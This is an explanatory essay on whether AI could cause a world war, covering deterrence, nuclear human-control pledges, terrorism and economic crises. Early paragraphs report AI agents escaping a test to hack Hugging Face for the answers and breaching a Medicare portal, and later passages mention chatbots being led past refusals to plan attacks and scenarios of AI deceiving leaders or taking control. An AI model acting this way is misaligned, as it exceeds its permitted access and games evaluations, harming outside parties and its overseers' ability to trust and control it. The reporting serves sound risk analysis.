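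The company had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed an address that Australia's Medicare agency keeps for security tips from the public. Staff read the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it was sent. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, calls the breach "obviously unacceptable", while his deputy calls its impact "relatively minor". According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, Albanese complained to Sam Altman, and the government set up a taskforce to consider whether anyone had broken the law.

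The second incident was the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents, taking a test called ExploitGym, escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. From 9 to 13 July they attacked Hugging Face because they expected to find the test's answers there. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. When they issued commands that could have destroyed data, they chose a setting that only simulates the result.

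Hugging Face said on 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but that it did not know which model was responsible. It had already reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI did not publicly name its own models until 21 July and seems to have learned of their role only after reading about the attack. A source told PBS that people who hear of a cyberattack think of states and hacker groups, not companies.

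Neither incident became a conflict between states. Hugging Face and OpenAI are both American companies, so there was no foreign government to blame. The Chinese connection was helpful, since an open Chinese model assisted with the defence, as Sherman (2026) notes in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*. Forlini explains that Anthropic's models had refused much of the work. Australia is a close American ally, and its government learned of the breach from the same email that identified who was responsible, so it never had to guess. In both cases the damage was small and there was no military crisis at the time.

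The delays would have mattered much more if the agents had broken into a Chinese military network instead. Five days passed after Hugging Face's announcement before anyone said publicly who had attacked it. A government in a standoff might feel unable to wait that long, or to trust a foreign company's explanation.

Governments can also choose to be patient. In July 2026 an attacker used AI to map 21 connected Taiwanese government systems in about four days, break into 85 accounts and take more than 2,500 personnel records. SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems* reports that many people suspected China, but Taiwan did not say who was responsible. Despite a long history of Chinese cyberattacks, Taiwan did not retaliate in public. Stealing records is much less serious than attacking nuclear forces, however, so this restraint is only weak evidence about a worse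 case.

### How a regional war could draw in the great powers

None of these mistakes would be enough for a world war unless several great powers were drawn into fighting one another. Kempkey and colleagues describe how this might happen when a smaller war is already under way. Their model multiplies four factors:

Risk of great-power war = rate of regional wars × share that draw in great powers on opposing sides × share of those that escalate × (1 − share that leaders manage to de-escalate)

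The model's factors are given without numbers, but invented ones can show how it works. Suppose that ten regional wars begin in a decade, that great powers back opposing sides in 20% of them, that 10% of those escalate dangerously, and that leaders defuse 95% of the dangerous cases. The risk over the decade is 10 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.01, or about 1%. When de-escalation nearly always works, a small drop in its reliability matters a great deal. If leaders defused only 90% of the dangerous cases, the risk would double to about 2%, even with no more wars or dangerous confrontations than before.

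Kempkey and colleagues think it somewhat likely that AI will worsen the last three factors. Cheap, deniable AI weapons make it easier for great powers to take part in other countries' wars. Autonomous systems and shorter decision times add to the pressure to escalate, and disinformation makes it harder for rivals to calm a crisis. They worry about the South China Sea, among other places. If Chinese and Philippine vessels clashed near Second Thomas Shoal, a disputed reef, the United States could come under pressure to honour its defence treaty with the Philippines. Smaller wars are also common. In 2024 researchers counted 61 active conflicts involving at least one state, the most since their records began in 1946.

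The main evidence against the model is that none of the Cold War's dozens of proxy wars became a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues answer that the danger was high but leaders managed it, helped by communication channels, hours in which to decide and a shared understanding of each other's limits. AI could weaken the communication channels and reduce the time to decide. Their count of zero also leaves out the fighting between American and Chinese troops in Korea, which was a great-power war if China already counted as a great power in 1950. That war did not spread to other regions, though.

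They rate only whether a factor is likely to rise or fall, not by how much, and they concede that the total increase in risk may be small. Deniable weapons may help to prevent escalation, since a government that can hide its part in a war can also withdraw without embarrassment. The model is therefore a reason to take regional wars seriously when thinking about AI, but it cannot be used to estimate how much more likely AI makes a world war.

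### Could AI give leaders more time?

The same technology might prevent mistakes. Messmer argues that AI can find patterns in sensor data faster and more thoroughly than people can, and that leaders could use the time saved to think and de-escalate. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. If analysts needed ten minutes to confirm a launch and AI reduced this to two, a president would have eight more minutes to decide. AI might also recognise that a strange reflection from clouds is not a missile, so that an officer in Petrov's position would not have to judge whether the alarm was real.

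The Hugging Face break-in offers some support for this reply. The company's staff used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually have taken days. They learned what the intruder had done, but not who it was. Security specialists disagree about whether AI will make attackers easier to identify. In IT Brew's *AI is complicating cyber attribution*, Joe Saunders of RunSafe Security expects attackers to use AI to imitate one another, while Tim Chang of Thales says it has also made defenders better at tracing suspicious traffic.

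Faster analysis gives leaders more time only if they wait before acting. They might act sooner instead, particularly if they thought the other side was about to. In the Iran campaign, at least, American forces appear to have used AI's speed to hit more targets rather than to spend longer checking each one.

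## The view that AI is unlikely to cause a world war

James Fearon, whose theory of bargaining helps to explain why a rising power might provoke an attack, doubts that even extremely powerful AI will cause a world war. In a chapter of the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that even superintelligence is unlikely to undo what he calls the nuclear revolution. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, and nobody has a reliable way to stop a well-prepared state from doing so.

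Fearon's main example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have needed a strong ally to survive an attack by a determined great power. The United States now has thousands more warheads than North Korea, but it cannot safely invade and has not been able to make Kim Jong Un give up his weapons. Fearon concludes that even a huge economic boom driven by AI would not let one nuclear power conquer another.

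### Why retaliation is so hard to prevent

To escape the threat of retaliation, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all the enemy's nuclear weapons or a near-perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to provide either.

In a first strike, the attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the enemy has 200 weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 200 is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%. Even with a 99.9% chance of destroying each weapon, there would be about an 18% chance that at least one survived.

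The attacker would not know which figure was right, because nobody can realistically test such an attack. An air traffic system is also complicated, but its engineers can learn from millions of flights, whereas a first strike happens once, against an enemy trying to stop it.

A defender can, for example, build decoys, which force the attacker to find and hit more targets. The defender can also make choices at random. If a general tosses a coin in private to decide where to attack, no AI, however intelligent, can know the result before the order goes out. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not reach them.

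To protect nuclear command systems from cyberattack, Fearon proposes "air-gapping" them more thoroughly, which means keeping their computers physically disconnected from outside networks. Some orders have to travel by radio, but he expects that strong encryption and printed tables of random codes could protect them. Even a successful hack would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Fearon offers no defence against an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who run the system, though he doubts that nuclear war would then be among the five worst problems.

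Missile defence faces similar difficulties. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys can overwhelm the interceptors. Even a perfect system would stop only missiles. Governments have never managed to keep out illegal drugs, and Fearon sees no reason why smugglers could not bring in small nuclear bombs the same way. In 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields. Russia is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could travel long distances underwater, apparently in part because it fears American missile defences.

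Such countermeasures would also be dangerous. A bomb hidden near a foreign city could go off by mistake, and a missile that accepts no messages after launch could not be called back. Fearon accepts that an arms race to preserve the ability to retaliate could be expensive and risky.

### The limits of combining sensor data

Fearon draws on *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, a 2023 book by RAND researcher Edward Geist. Geist studied sensor fusion, which combines data from satellites, radars and other instruments into one picture of where everything is. According to Fearon, Geist thinks theoretical computer science shows that no AI could do this well enough for a fully successful first strike. The attacker would have too little information and too many possibilities to consider, and even a quantum computer might not be enough.

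For example, suppose a camera satellite and a radar satellite each detect 20 vehicles, and an analyst must work out which radar signal belongs to which vehicle in the photographs. There are about 2.4 billion billion ways to pair them, and every decoy adds another object to match. Good software can find the best set of pairs without trying every combination, but with a third sensor, no known method is guaranteed to find the best match quickly.

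Computers often find good approximate answers to problems they cannot solve exactly. That might be enough for a delivery company planning its routes, but if an approximate answer missed one missile submarine, the attacker could lose several cities.

The argument is weaker for small arsenals, because an attacker has fewer weapons to find. Fearon gives North Korea as an example of a state that nuclear weapons protect, but SIPRI's researchers consider its forces among the most exposed to AI-assisted attacks. The argument is much stronger for Russia, the United States and, increasingly, China, which have more weapons and more varied ways of delivering them.

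### An auction in risk

Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skilful side usually wins. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which the bids are risks of nuclear war. The side losing on the battlefield can still raise the risk, so how much each side cares about the dispute matters at least as much as the strength of its army.

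Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two nuclear powers are in a standoff over an island. Losing the island would be a loss of 10 for the defender, backing down would be a loss of 3 for the attacker, and nuclear war would be a loss of 100 for each. The defender should accept up to a 10% risk of nuclear war rather than give up the island, while the attacker should back down once the risk passes 3%. Better AI in the attacker's army would change neither limit. But the risk of nuclear war could still reach 3% before the attacker backed down, and could go higher if the attacker thought the defender was bluffing.

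Fearon's argument implies that conquest is unlikely, but it does not rule out a great-power war. He says the risk of nuclear war grows the more both sides care about a dispute, and he lists Taiwan among the dangerous ones. He also accepts that a state with better AI might seize less important territory, much as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh. China might use AI to find and disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

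On the whole, he guesses that AI will help defenders more than attackers, who have to cross open ground where better sensors and weapons can find and hit them. He also thinks the fear of hidden cyberattacks could discourage war a little, because a commander who suspects that an enemy has hacked his systems has reason to doubt that a complicated offensive will work. This would not hold if only one side could hack the other.

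### What leaders believe, and what nobody can imagine

Fearon's argument is mostly about what AI could actually do, but Karl Mueller stresses that leaders could attack because of a false belief. Rendall and colleagues think that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make leaders quick to attack in a crisis. Geist had himself published a paper on AI and nuclear war with his colleague Andrew Lohn in 2018. The accompanying RAND commentary, *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?*, warned that AI could make nuclear war more likely without controlling a weapon.

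Fearon grants much of this. He doubts that a leader would plan a first strike just because AI had improved the odds, since few political goals would be worth the risk. He worries more that, in an intense crisis, each side might fear that the other was about to strike. He proposes making retaliatory forces harder to destroy, which would help only if leaders on both sides understood that it had worked.

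Mueller does not predict war either. He points out that even if AI gave leaders a motive to use force, they would still have to decide that force was a good idea despite the likely consequences. He thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. This is a good reason to doubt that a stray drone could start a world war by itself, but it is less reassuring about false alarms, because a president who retaliated against an attack that never happened would be making a deliberate decision based on false information.

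Fearon says that if people may imagine any AI ability that physics allows, they can invent endless threats, and no policy could protect against them all. He compares this to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. He also asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by assumption, nobody can conceive of. Rendall and colleagues' more basic objection is that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger. Humans guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas guessing how humans could defeat them.

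This is a good reason not to treat the chance as zero, but it does not show how large the chance is. Some of Fearon's limits also apply however clever the attacker is. For example, a superintelligence without the necessary information could not predict a private coin toss any better than a person could.

### Kreps on the dangerous period before AGI

Sarah Kreps considers the uncertain period before AGI the most dangerous. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply unsure of each other's abilities and limits and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, she argues that faster progress would shorten the dangerous period, provided that governments and companies could see roughly how far their rivals had got. Published test results and figures for computing power might be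 enough to show this without revealing a model's design.

She thinks AGI itself could then help to keep the peace. A president considering a blockade could use it to forecast how the move would affect politics in the target country, or whether it would draw in allies. If rival governments used similar systems, they might expect similar consequences from the same move. Kreps thinks this uniformity, which critics often complain about in AI writing and art, would be useful in a crisis. Governments and companies would keep their own systems and agree only on common ways to test them and present the results.

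Kreps acknowledges that systems that agree could all be wrong in the same way, and that a state that was open about its progress could lose out to one that was not. Fearon doubts that anyone could tell whether an AI's forecasts of war were good, because there are so few comparable cases to test them on. Kreps also assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it comes within a few years, as many developers now expect, the uncertain period will be shorter, but governments will also have less time to agree on how to share information.

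### How AI might make war less likely

AI might help leaders judge one another better. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could be less prone to the emotions and mental shortcuts that distort human decisions. In 1914, for example, German leaders hoped Britain would stay out of the war. A trusted forecast that Britain would fight might have made them more cautious. Rendall and colleagues add that rapid economic growth could ease tensions by making scarce resources less worth fighting over.

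AI could also help to check whether states are keeping arms agreements. In 2021 American researchers found more than 100 apparent missile silos under construction in the Chinese desert by examining commercial satellite photographs. AI could search far more photographs, and do it every day. It could also help an attacker to find targets, but an attacker would need to be much more thorough than an inspector, because a country that attacked and missed five of 100 missile launchers could lose five cities. Inspectors who find 95 of the 100 can usually tell whether a country is cheating on a large scale.

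Agreements to limit AI itself are harder to check. Brundage suggests starting with computer chips. Each chip can do only a limited number of calculations a second, so inspectors who knew where the most advanced chips were could ask what each large group of them had been used for. The aim would be to reduce "dark compute", computing power that nobody has accounted for.

Finally, AI could catch dangerous human mistakes. In 2007 an American air crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana because ground staff had loaded the wrong missiles. Nobody noticed that the warheads were missing for about a day and a half. Software that tracked every warhead might have raised the alarm before take-off. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) identifies similar opportunities in maintenance, planning and "surety", the military term for keeping nuclear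 weapons safe and under control. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, covers a February 2026 discussion in which experts also looked for ways to use AI to reduce nuclear dangers, though they saw plenty of need for rules on its use in command systems.

Most of these benefits are still proposals.

### Could AI cause extinction through nuclear war?

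In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it.

The researchers found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI fired all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive because humans are so numerous and widely spread. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. They could not rule out extinction from engineered diseases or extremely powerful greenhouse gases.

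According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the study considered several ways in which AI could lead to nuclear use:

- A government deliberately makes AI part of its decision process.
- AI deceives leaders with propaganda or falsified sensor data.
- AI takes control without permission at a time when safeguards are weak.

RAND's finding that AI could not "at present" cause nuclear use may therefore not last.

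To cause human extinction by any method, an AI would need to have that goal, control the necessary physical systems, persuade or deceive people for long enough, and keep working after the people who maintain it died. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI which had permanently taken control would not need to act quickly and could later kill anyone who survived a first disaster.

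Both sides are arguing about whether anyone would survive. A nuclear war that killed a billion people would not count as extinction, but it would be by far the worst war in history. The study is a reason to doubt the most extreme predictions about AI and nuclear weapons, but it has little bearing on whether AI could start a world war. Vermeer regards nuclear war as a more real danger than "AI doom" and recommends cutting the number of nuclear weapons.

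### Promises to keep humans in control

Sceptics also point out that leaders are reluctant to let a machine decide on nuclear war. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that authoritarian leaders are especially unlikely to share that decision. In China, it belongs to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised human control in some form, or at least endorsed the idea. Israel and North Korea have not. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, which the association last reviewed in July 2026, collects the statements:

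| State | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | A human stays "in the loop" in all cases for informing and carrying out the president's nuclear decisions (2026) |
| United Kingdom | Humans keep political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, however it uses AI (2022) |
| France | Humans keep control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out nuclear decisions (2022, in a joint paper with the United States and the United Kingdom) |
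| Russia | Human judgement plays a decisive role, under strict oversight by the top leadership (2026) |
| China | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024, with the United States) |
| India | Nuclear decisions will remain under human control (2026) |
| Pakistan | It supports the principle and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it |

China's statement came out of a meeting between President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House text quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024), the two leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use ..." and called for prudence in developing military AI. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said neither country had seemed about to hand control to AI. He called the principle "a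 good place to start", according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but left a much less clear record. The next day Scott Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, but its account did not mention military operations (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Voice of America reported that the agreement Bessent described did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*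 (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how it will work.

Bessent's version covers far more than the 2024 statement because it also applies to conventional operations. But it rests on his spoken account, which did not specifically mention nuclear weapons, and nobody has defined a "major" operation.

The older pledges have similar gaps. The Pentagon defines a human "in the loop" as someone who must select and authorise each target, whereas a human "on the loop" can only interrupt a machine that is already acting. The nuclear powers have not agreed on such definitions, and the Arms Control Association knows of no active talks among them on how to enforce the principle. Russia has objected to putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define it. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus*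 (2025) finds that even individual governments' positions are often unclear.

Countries also can't easily check what software their rivals use. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* therefore puts more weight on limits that states impose on themselves. A state could abandon these limits in an emergency. Rendall and colleagues recall the Soviet "dead hand", a system for launching a retaliatory strike if an attack had killed the country's leaders. They think a weaker state that feared losing its deterrent might be tempted to automate its decisions too.

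Most of the pledges also don't cover the advice that leaders receive. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* lists decision-making as only one of five functions of American nuclear command and control. Another is monitoring the situation, which includes working out whether an attack is under way. The American, British and French wording does refer to "informing" decisions, but it requires only that humans stay involved, so an officer could still pass on an assessment written by an AI. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, share SIPRI's worry about the influence of such advice, as do advisers to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington research group. NTI (2025) describes a human in the loop as possibly necessary but not sufficient. Humans were making every decision when American forces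 prepared to board the Chinese ship in the spring of 2026.

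## The view that terrorism is the more immediate danger

James Fearon doubts that AI will start a world war, but he worries about terrorism. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he expects AGI would threaten people's physical safety mainly by helping individuals and small groups obtain weapons of mass destruction. Those who put terrorism first can add that terrorists already kill thousands of people every year, while the great powers have not openly fought one another for decades.

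Terrorists can also strike without deterrence failing first. A terrorist group usually has no cities that an enemy could destroy in return, and its members may be willing to die, so Fearon's main reason for thinking that nuclear powers will hold back doesn't apply to terrorists.

### How many people terrorists kill

Terrorists killed 5,582 people in 2,944 attacks in 2025, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026*. That was 28% fewer deaths than in 2024 and about half the 10,882 deaths in 2015, the worst year since the figures began in 2007.

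Five countries accounted for 70% of terrorism deaths in 2025: Pakistan (1,139), Burkina Faso (846), Nigeria (750), Niger (703) and the Democratic Republic of the Congo (467). Only 1% of deaths occurred outside countries already in conflict. In Western countries deaths nearly quadrupled, but only to 57.

Terrorist groups can kill fewer people without getting weaker. In Burkina Faso they killed 157 civilians in 2025, down from 996 the year before, but the number of soldiers and police they killed rose from 419 to 643. The Institute for Economics & Peace thinks jihadists in the region are sparing civilians to win support in territory they have recently taken. The institute's totals include attacks on soldiers, so counting only violence against civilians as terrorism would give a lower figure.

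The deadliest attack of 2025 came in October, when an al-Qaeda affiliate killed about 120 soldiers at a military position in northern Burkina Faso. The deadliest attack of 2024 killed 237 people, and Hamas's attack on Israel, the deadliest of 2023, killed more than 1,100. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed almost 3,000. The worst attacks using guns, bombs or hijacked aircraft have killed hundreds or a few thousand people.

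### Why the average hides the worst case

A biological attack could kill far more people than ordinary terrorist attacks do, so past death tolls can understate the danger of terrorism. Suppose, using made-up figures, that ordinary attacks kill 6,000 people a year, and that each year there is also a 1 in 500 chance of a biological attack that kills 10 million. That risk would add an average of 20,000 deaths a year, more than three times as many as ordinary attacks cause. Yet there would be a 98% chance of no biological attack in a given decade, and the statistics for that decade would show only the 6,000 deaths a year.

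The fall in deaths since 2015 is therefore almost no evidence of how likely a biological attack is. But if the chance were 1 in 50,000, such an attack would add an average of only 200 deaths a year. Nobody has the data to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

Fearon explains that biological weapons have been hard for terrorists to use because someone who learns how to make an agent still has to produce and deliver it on a large scale, which is difficult and gives the authorities more chances to notice. A highly infectious disease would remove much of this obstacle because it would spread by itself. If AGI allowed anyone to design, build and release such a pathogen, Fearon writes, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try. Experts disagree about whether anyone could design a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic.

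Fearon is slightly less worried about governments because they have to fear retaliation, can agree on arms control, and would struggle to keep their own populations from getting sick.

MI5, Britain's domestic security service, also puts biological weapons first among the ways people could misuse AI. Its head, Ken McCallum, said in his annual speech in October 2026 that he gave this danger the greatest weight, though it was "not yet realised" (LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*). He distinguished the risk of AI giving existing knowledge to unsophisticated attackers from the risk of it creating new pathogens. MI5 has set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre to separate "the bluster from the realities", according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*.

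### Attempts, success and severity

Kempkey and colleagues, whose model of regional wars multiplies the steps by which a small war could draw in the great powers, treat catastrophic terrorism in a similar way:

Expected harm = rate of attempts × share that succeed × severity of a successful attack

If AI increased both the number of attempted attacks and their success rate by half, the expected harm would rise to 2.25 times its present level. If AI instead allowed each successful attack to kill 100 times as many people, the expected harm would rise a hundredfold with the same number of attempts and the same success rate.

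They consider three ways in which AI, combined with smaller wars, could affect these factors. They use the British intelligence agencies' rating scale, on which "unlikely" means a chance of about 25–35%, a "realistic possibility" 40–50%, "likely" 55–75% and "highly likely" 80–90%. The table gives their ratings for the future, as AI improves.

| Pathway | More attempts | More success | Greater severity | Confidence |
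|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters and weapons spread from war zones | Unlikely | Highly likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI helps people plan attacks | Likely | Likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI helps groups work together | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Lowest of the three |

In war zones, fighters learn things that a manual or a chatbot could not teach them, such as how to use a weapon when someone is trying to stop them. Members of Mexican drug cartels, for example, have reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn more about drones. The cartels carried out five drone attacks in 2020 and 260 in the first half of 2023, although the attacks were already increasing before the reports about the legion. So far, human skill has spread this way, rather than AI.

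AI can also give a lone plotter some of the help that once required an accomplice. The plotter can ask it questions, which a manual can't answer, and avoids the risk that an accomplice is an informer. Cooperation between groups is the most speculative of the three pathways. Iran spent four decades building its network of allied armed groups. Kempkey and colleagues think AI might shorten such work, but they know of no case in which it has.

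They don't rate greater severity as more likely than not on any pathway, and they call it unlikely for planning with today's AI. Yet severity is the factor that matters most in a biological attack. They say the overall effect could be lower than they think, or significantly higher, particularly for biological terrorism. As with their model of regional wars, the ratings show how likely a factor is to rise, not by how much.

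### What terrorists have done with AI so far

Extremists used AI mainly for propaganda until recently, but in 2025 more of them used it to plan attacks, the German broadcaster DW reported. Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorists' use of the internet, has identified 30 cases in which terrorists used AI in their plots, which killed more than 70 people in total (The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026)). One was the car bombing that killed at least a dozen people near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025. A member of the group behind it had used ChatGPT and YouTube for research.

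These deaths occurred in attacks whose planners used AI, but AI did not necessarily cause them. The Delhi group might have found what it needed without a chatbot. Kempkey and colleagues cite several other cases from 2025, including the truck attack in New Orleans, and find little evidence that AI made the attacks deadlier than older methods would have.

Stronger evidence comes from Nigeria, where 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram described its methods to a researcher. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, they said the group had used leading AI systems since 2023 to make its weapons more lethal, learn from failed attacks and avoid detection. Deaths from terrorism in Nigeria rose by 46% in 2025, and Boko Haram and a rival group were responsible for most of them. This fits the former members' account but doesn't show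 that AI caused the increase. The researcher adds that no case has yet reached the catastrophic level that AI safety experts warn about.

Developers' safeguards stop only some of this misuse. When Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 AI models, about a third of the answers contained something an attacker could use, The National reports. In an American government test in May 2026, four leading chatbots at first refused to plan attacks but later planned them, though their developers say they have since improved security (Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok fail US safety tests*). Models that anyone can download are a harder problem, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall a model once it is public. Tech Against Terrorism tested two models with their safeguards removed, and one complied with 89% of dangerous requests and the other with all of them.

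### Wars kill far more people

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden recorded roughly 129,000 battle deaths in 2024 in conflicts involving at least one state, about 17 times the 7,714 deaths in terrorist attacks that year. The two counts overlap because many of the attacks were part of civil wars. The Second World War killed at least 60 million people, more than terrorists would kill in 10,000 years at the 2025 rate.

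Physical barriers have also kept attacks small. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and its own laboratories, but its attempts to kill people with biological agents failed. It then released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995 and killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than it had hoped. Kempkey and colleagues point out that bomb-making manuals have been freely available for decades without causing a surge in sophisticated attacks. Would-be attackers still have to get materials, build something that works and avoid the police.

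AI could weaken some of these barriers. Kempkey and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which AI agents planned chemical reactions, ran them with robotic equipment and used the results to improve the next attempt. Agents still can't get past the checks on sales of dangerous chemicals or carry a weapon into a guarded building. The barriers are a good reason to think a catastrophic attack is improbable this year, but a weaker reason to think it will still be improbable in five years.

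One weakness in the case for putting terrorism first is that it's easy to combine the certainty of ordinary terrorism with the potential scale of biological terrorism, which makes terrorism look more urgent than either kind is by itself. Ordinary terrorism is immediate because it is killing people now, but it kills far fewer than war does. Biological terrorism could kill as many people as a world war, but an attack on that scale has not happened, and neither has a world war caused by AI.

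Security services have not put terrorism clearly ahead of other threats either. MI5 now counters as many threats from foreign states as from terrorists, McCallum said in the same speech (LBC's *'In this new world, we should expect to be tested'*), and its caseload of state threats has quadrupled in ten years.

Prioritizing terrorism has one political advantage. Fearon expects the United States and China will both want to keep AI-designed biological weapons away from small groups, just as Washington and Moscow both came to want to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. But an agreement would be harder to enforce than one on nuclear weapons, because the same research also produces medicines and vaccines.

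### When a terrorist attack starts a war

The First World War began with an attack that killed two people. On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a young Bosnian Serb, shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand and his wife in Sarajevo. He belonged to a small group of conspirators who had received weapons from Serbian officers. Austria-Hungary held Serbia responsible and declared war a month later. Russia backed Serbia, Germany backed Austria-Hungary, and within a week of the declaration Britain and France were fighting too.

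The attacks of September 2001 killed far more people but did not lead to a world war. The United States invaded Afghanistan within a month. In 2003 it invaded Iraq, which had played no part in the attacks, partly on the argument that terrorists might get weapons of mass destruction. These wars killed hundreds of thousands of people, but no great power was willing to fight for the Taliban or Saddam Hussein. How far a war spreads depends much more on alliances than on how many people the terrorists kill.

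This is why India and Pakistan are so worrying. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and in May it launched missiles at targets across the border. The two nuclear powers exchanged missile, drone and air attacks for four days before agreeing to a ceasefire. Kempkey and colleagues note that the two countries now have rival great powers behind them for the first time. After the ceasefire, India warned that it would treat future terrorist attacks as acts of war. But it did not strike Pakistan in the weeks after the deadly Red Fort bombing in India's capital, so the attack and the earlier warning did not make war inevitable.

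The Institute for Economics & Peace identifies cross-border attacks by militants as the main cause of the open conflict between Pakistan and Afghanistan in February 2026, when Pakistan declared a state of war and bombed Kabul and Kandahar.

Few of the thousands of terrorist attacks each year lead to fighting between states. When one does, its death toll is a poor guide to the harm that follows, so it makes little sense to rank terrorism and war as though they were unrelated. If terrorists used a chatbot to plan an attack in Kashmir, and an Indian intelligence system then wrongly linked them to the Pakistani army, AI would have contributed to both the attack and any war that followed. A biological attack could carry an even greater risk of war, because a government might be unable to tell whether an outbreak came from terrorists, a laboratory accident or a rival state.

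Some precautions therefore reduce both dangers. Keeping AI from helping terrorists removes possible triggers of war, and if rival governments had a reliable way to investigate an attack together, a small group of terrorists would be less likely to start a war.

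## The view that economic crisis is the more immediate danger

People who see economic crisis as the more immediate danger point to how regularly crises occur. Most people will never be near a terrorist attack, but almost everyone who works for forty years will live through several economic crises. According to the World Bank, world output per person has fallen five times since 1970, in 1975, 1982, 1991, 2009 and 2020. People who hold this view also argue that a crisis leaves governments with less money to deal with every other danger, including war and terrorism.

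### What past crises cost

Luc Laeven and Fabian Valencia, economists who built a database for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), counted 151 banking crises in roughly 165 countries between 1970 and 2017. That is about a 2% chance per country per year. At that rate, someone who works for 45 years in one country has about a 60% chance of seeing at least one, although crises come in clusters and some countries have many more than others.

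The crisis of 2008 was the worst since the 1930s. American lenders had given mortgages to people who could not repay them, and banks around the world had bought those mortgages in bundles. When house prices fell, nobody could tell which banks held the losses. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed that September, banks almost stopped lending to one another. In April 2008 the IMF had expected the world economy to grow by nearly 4% in 2009, but it shrank slightly. American unemployment doubled from 5% to 10%, and the number of people out of work worldwide rose by about 30 million.

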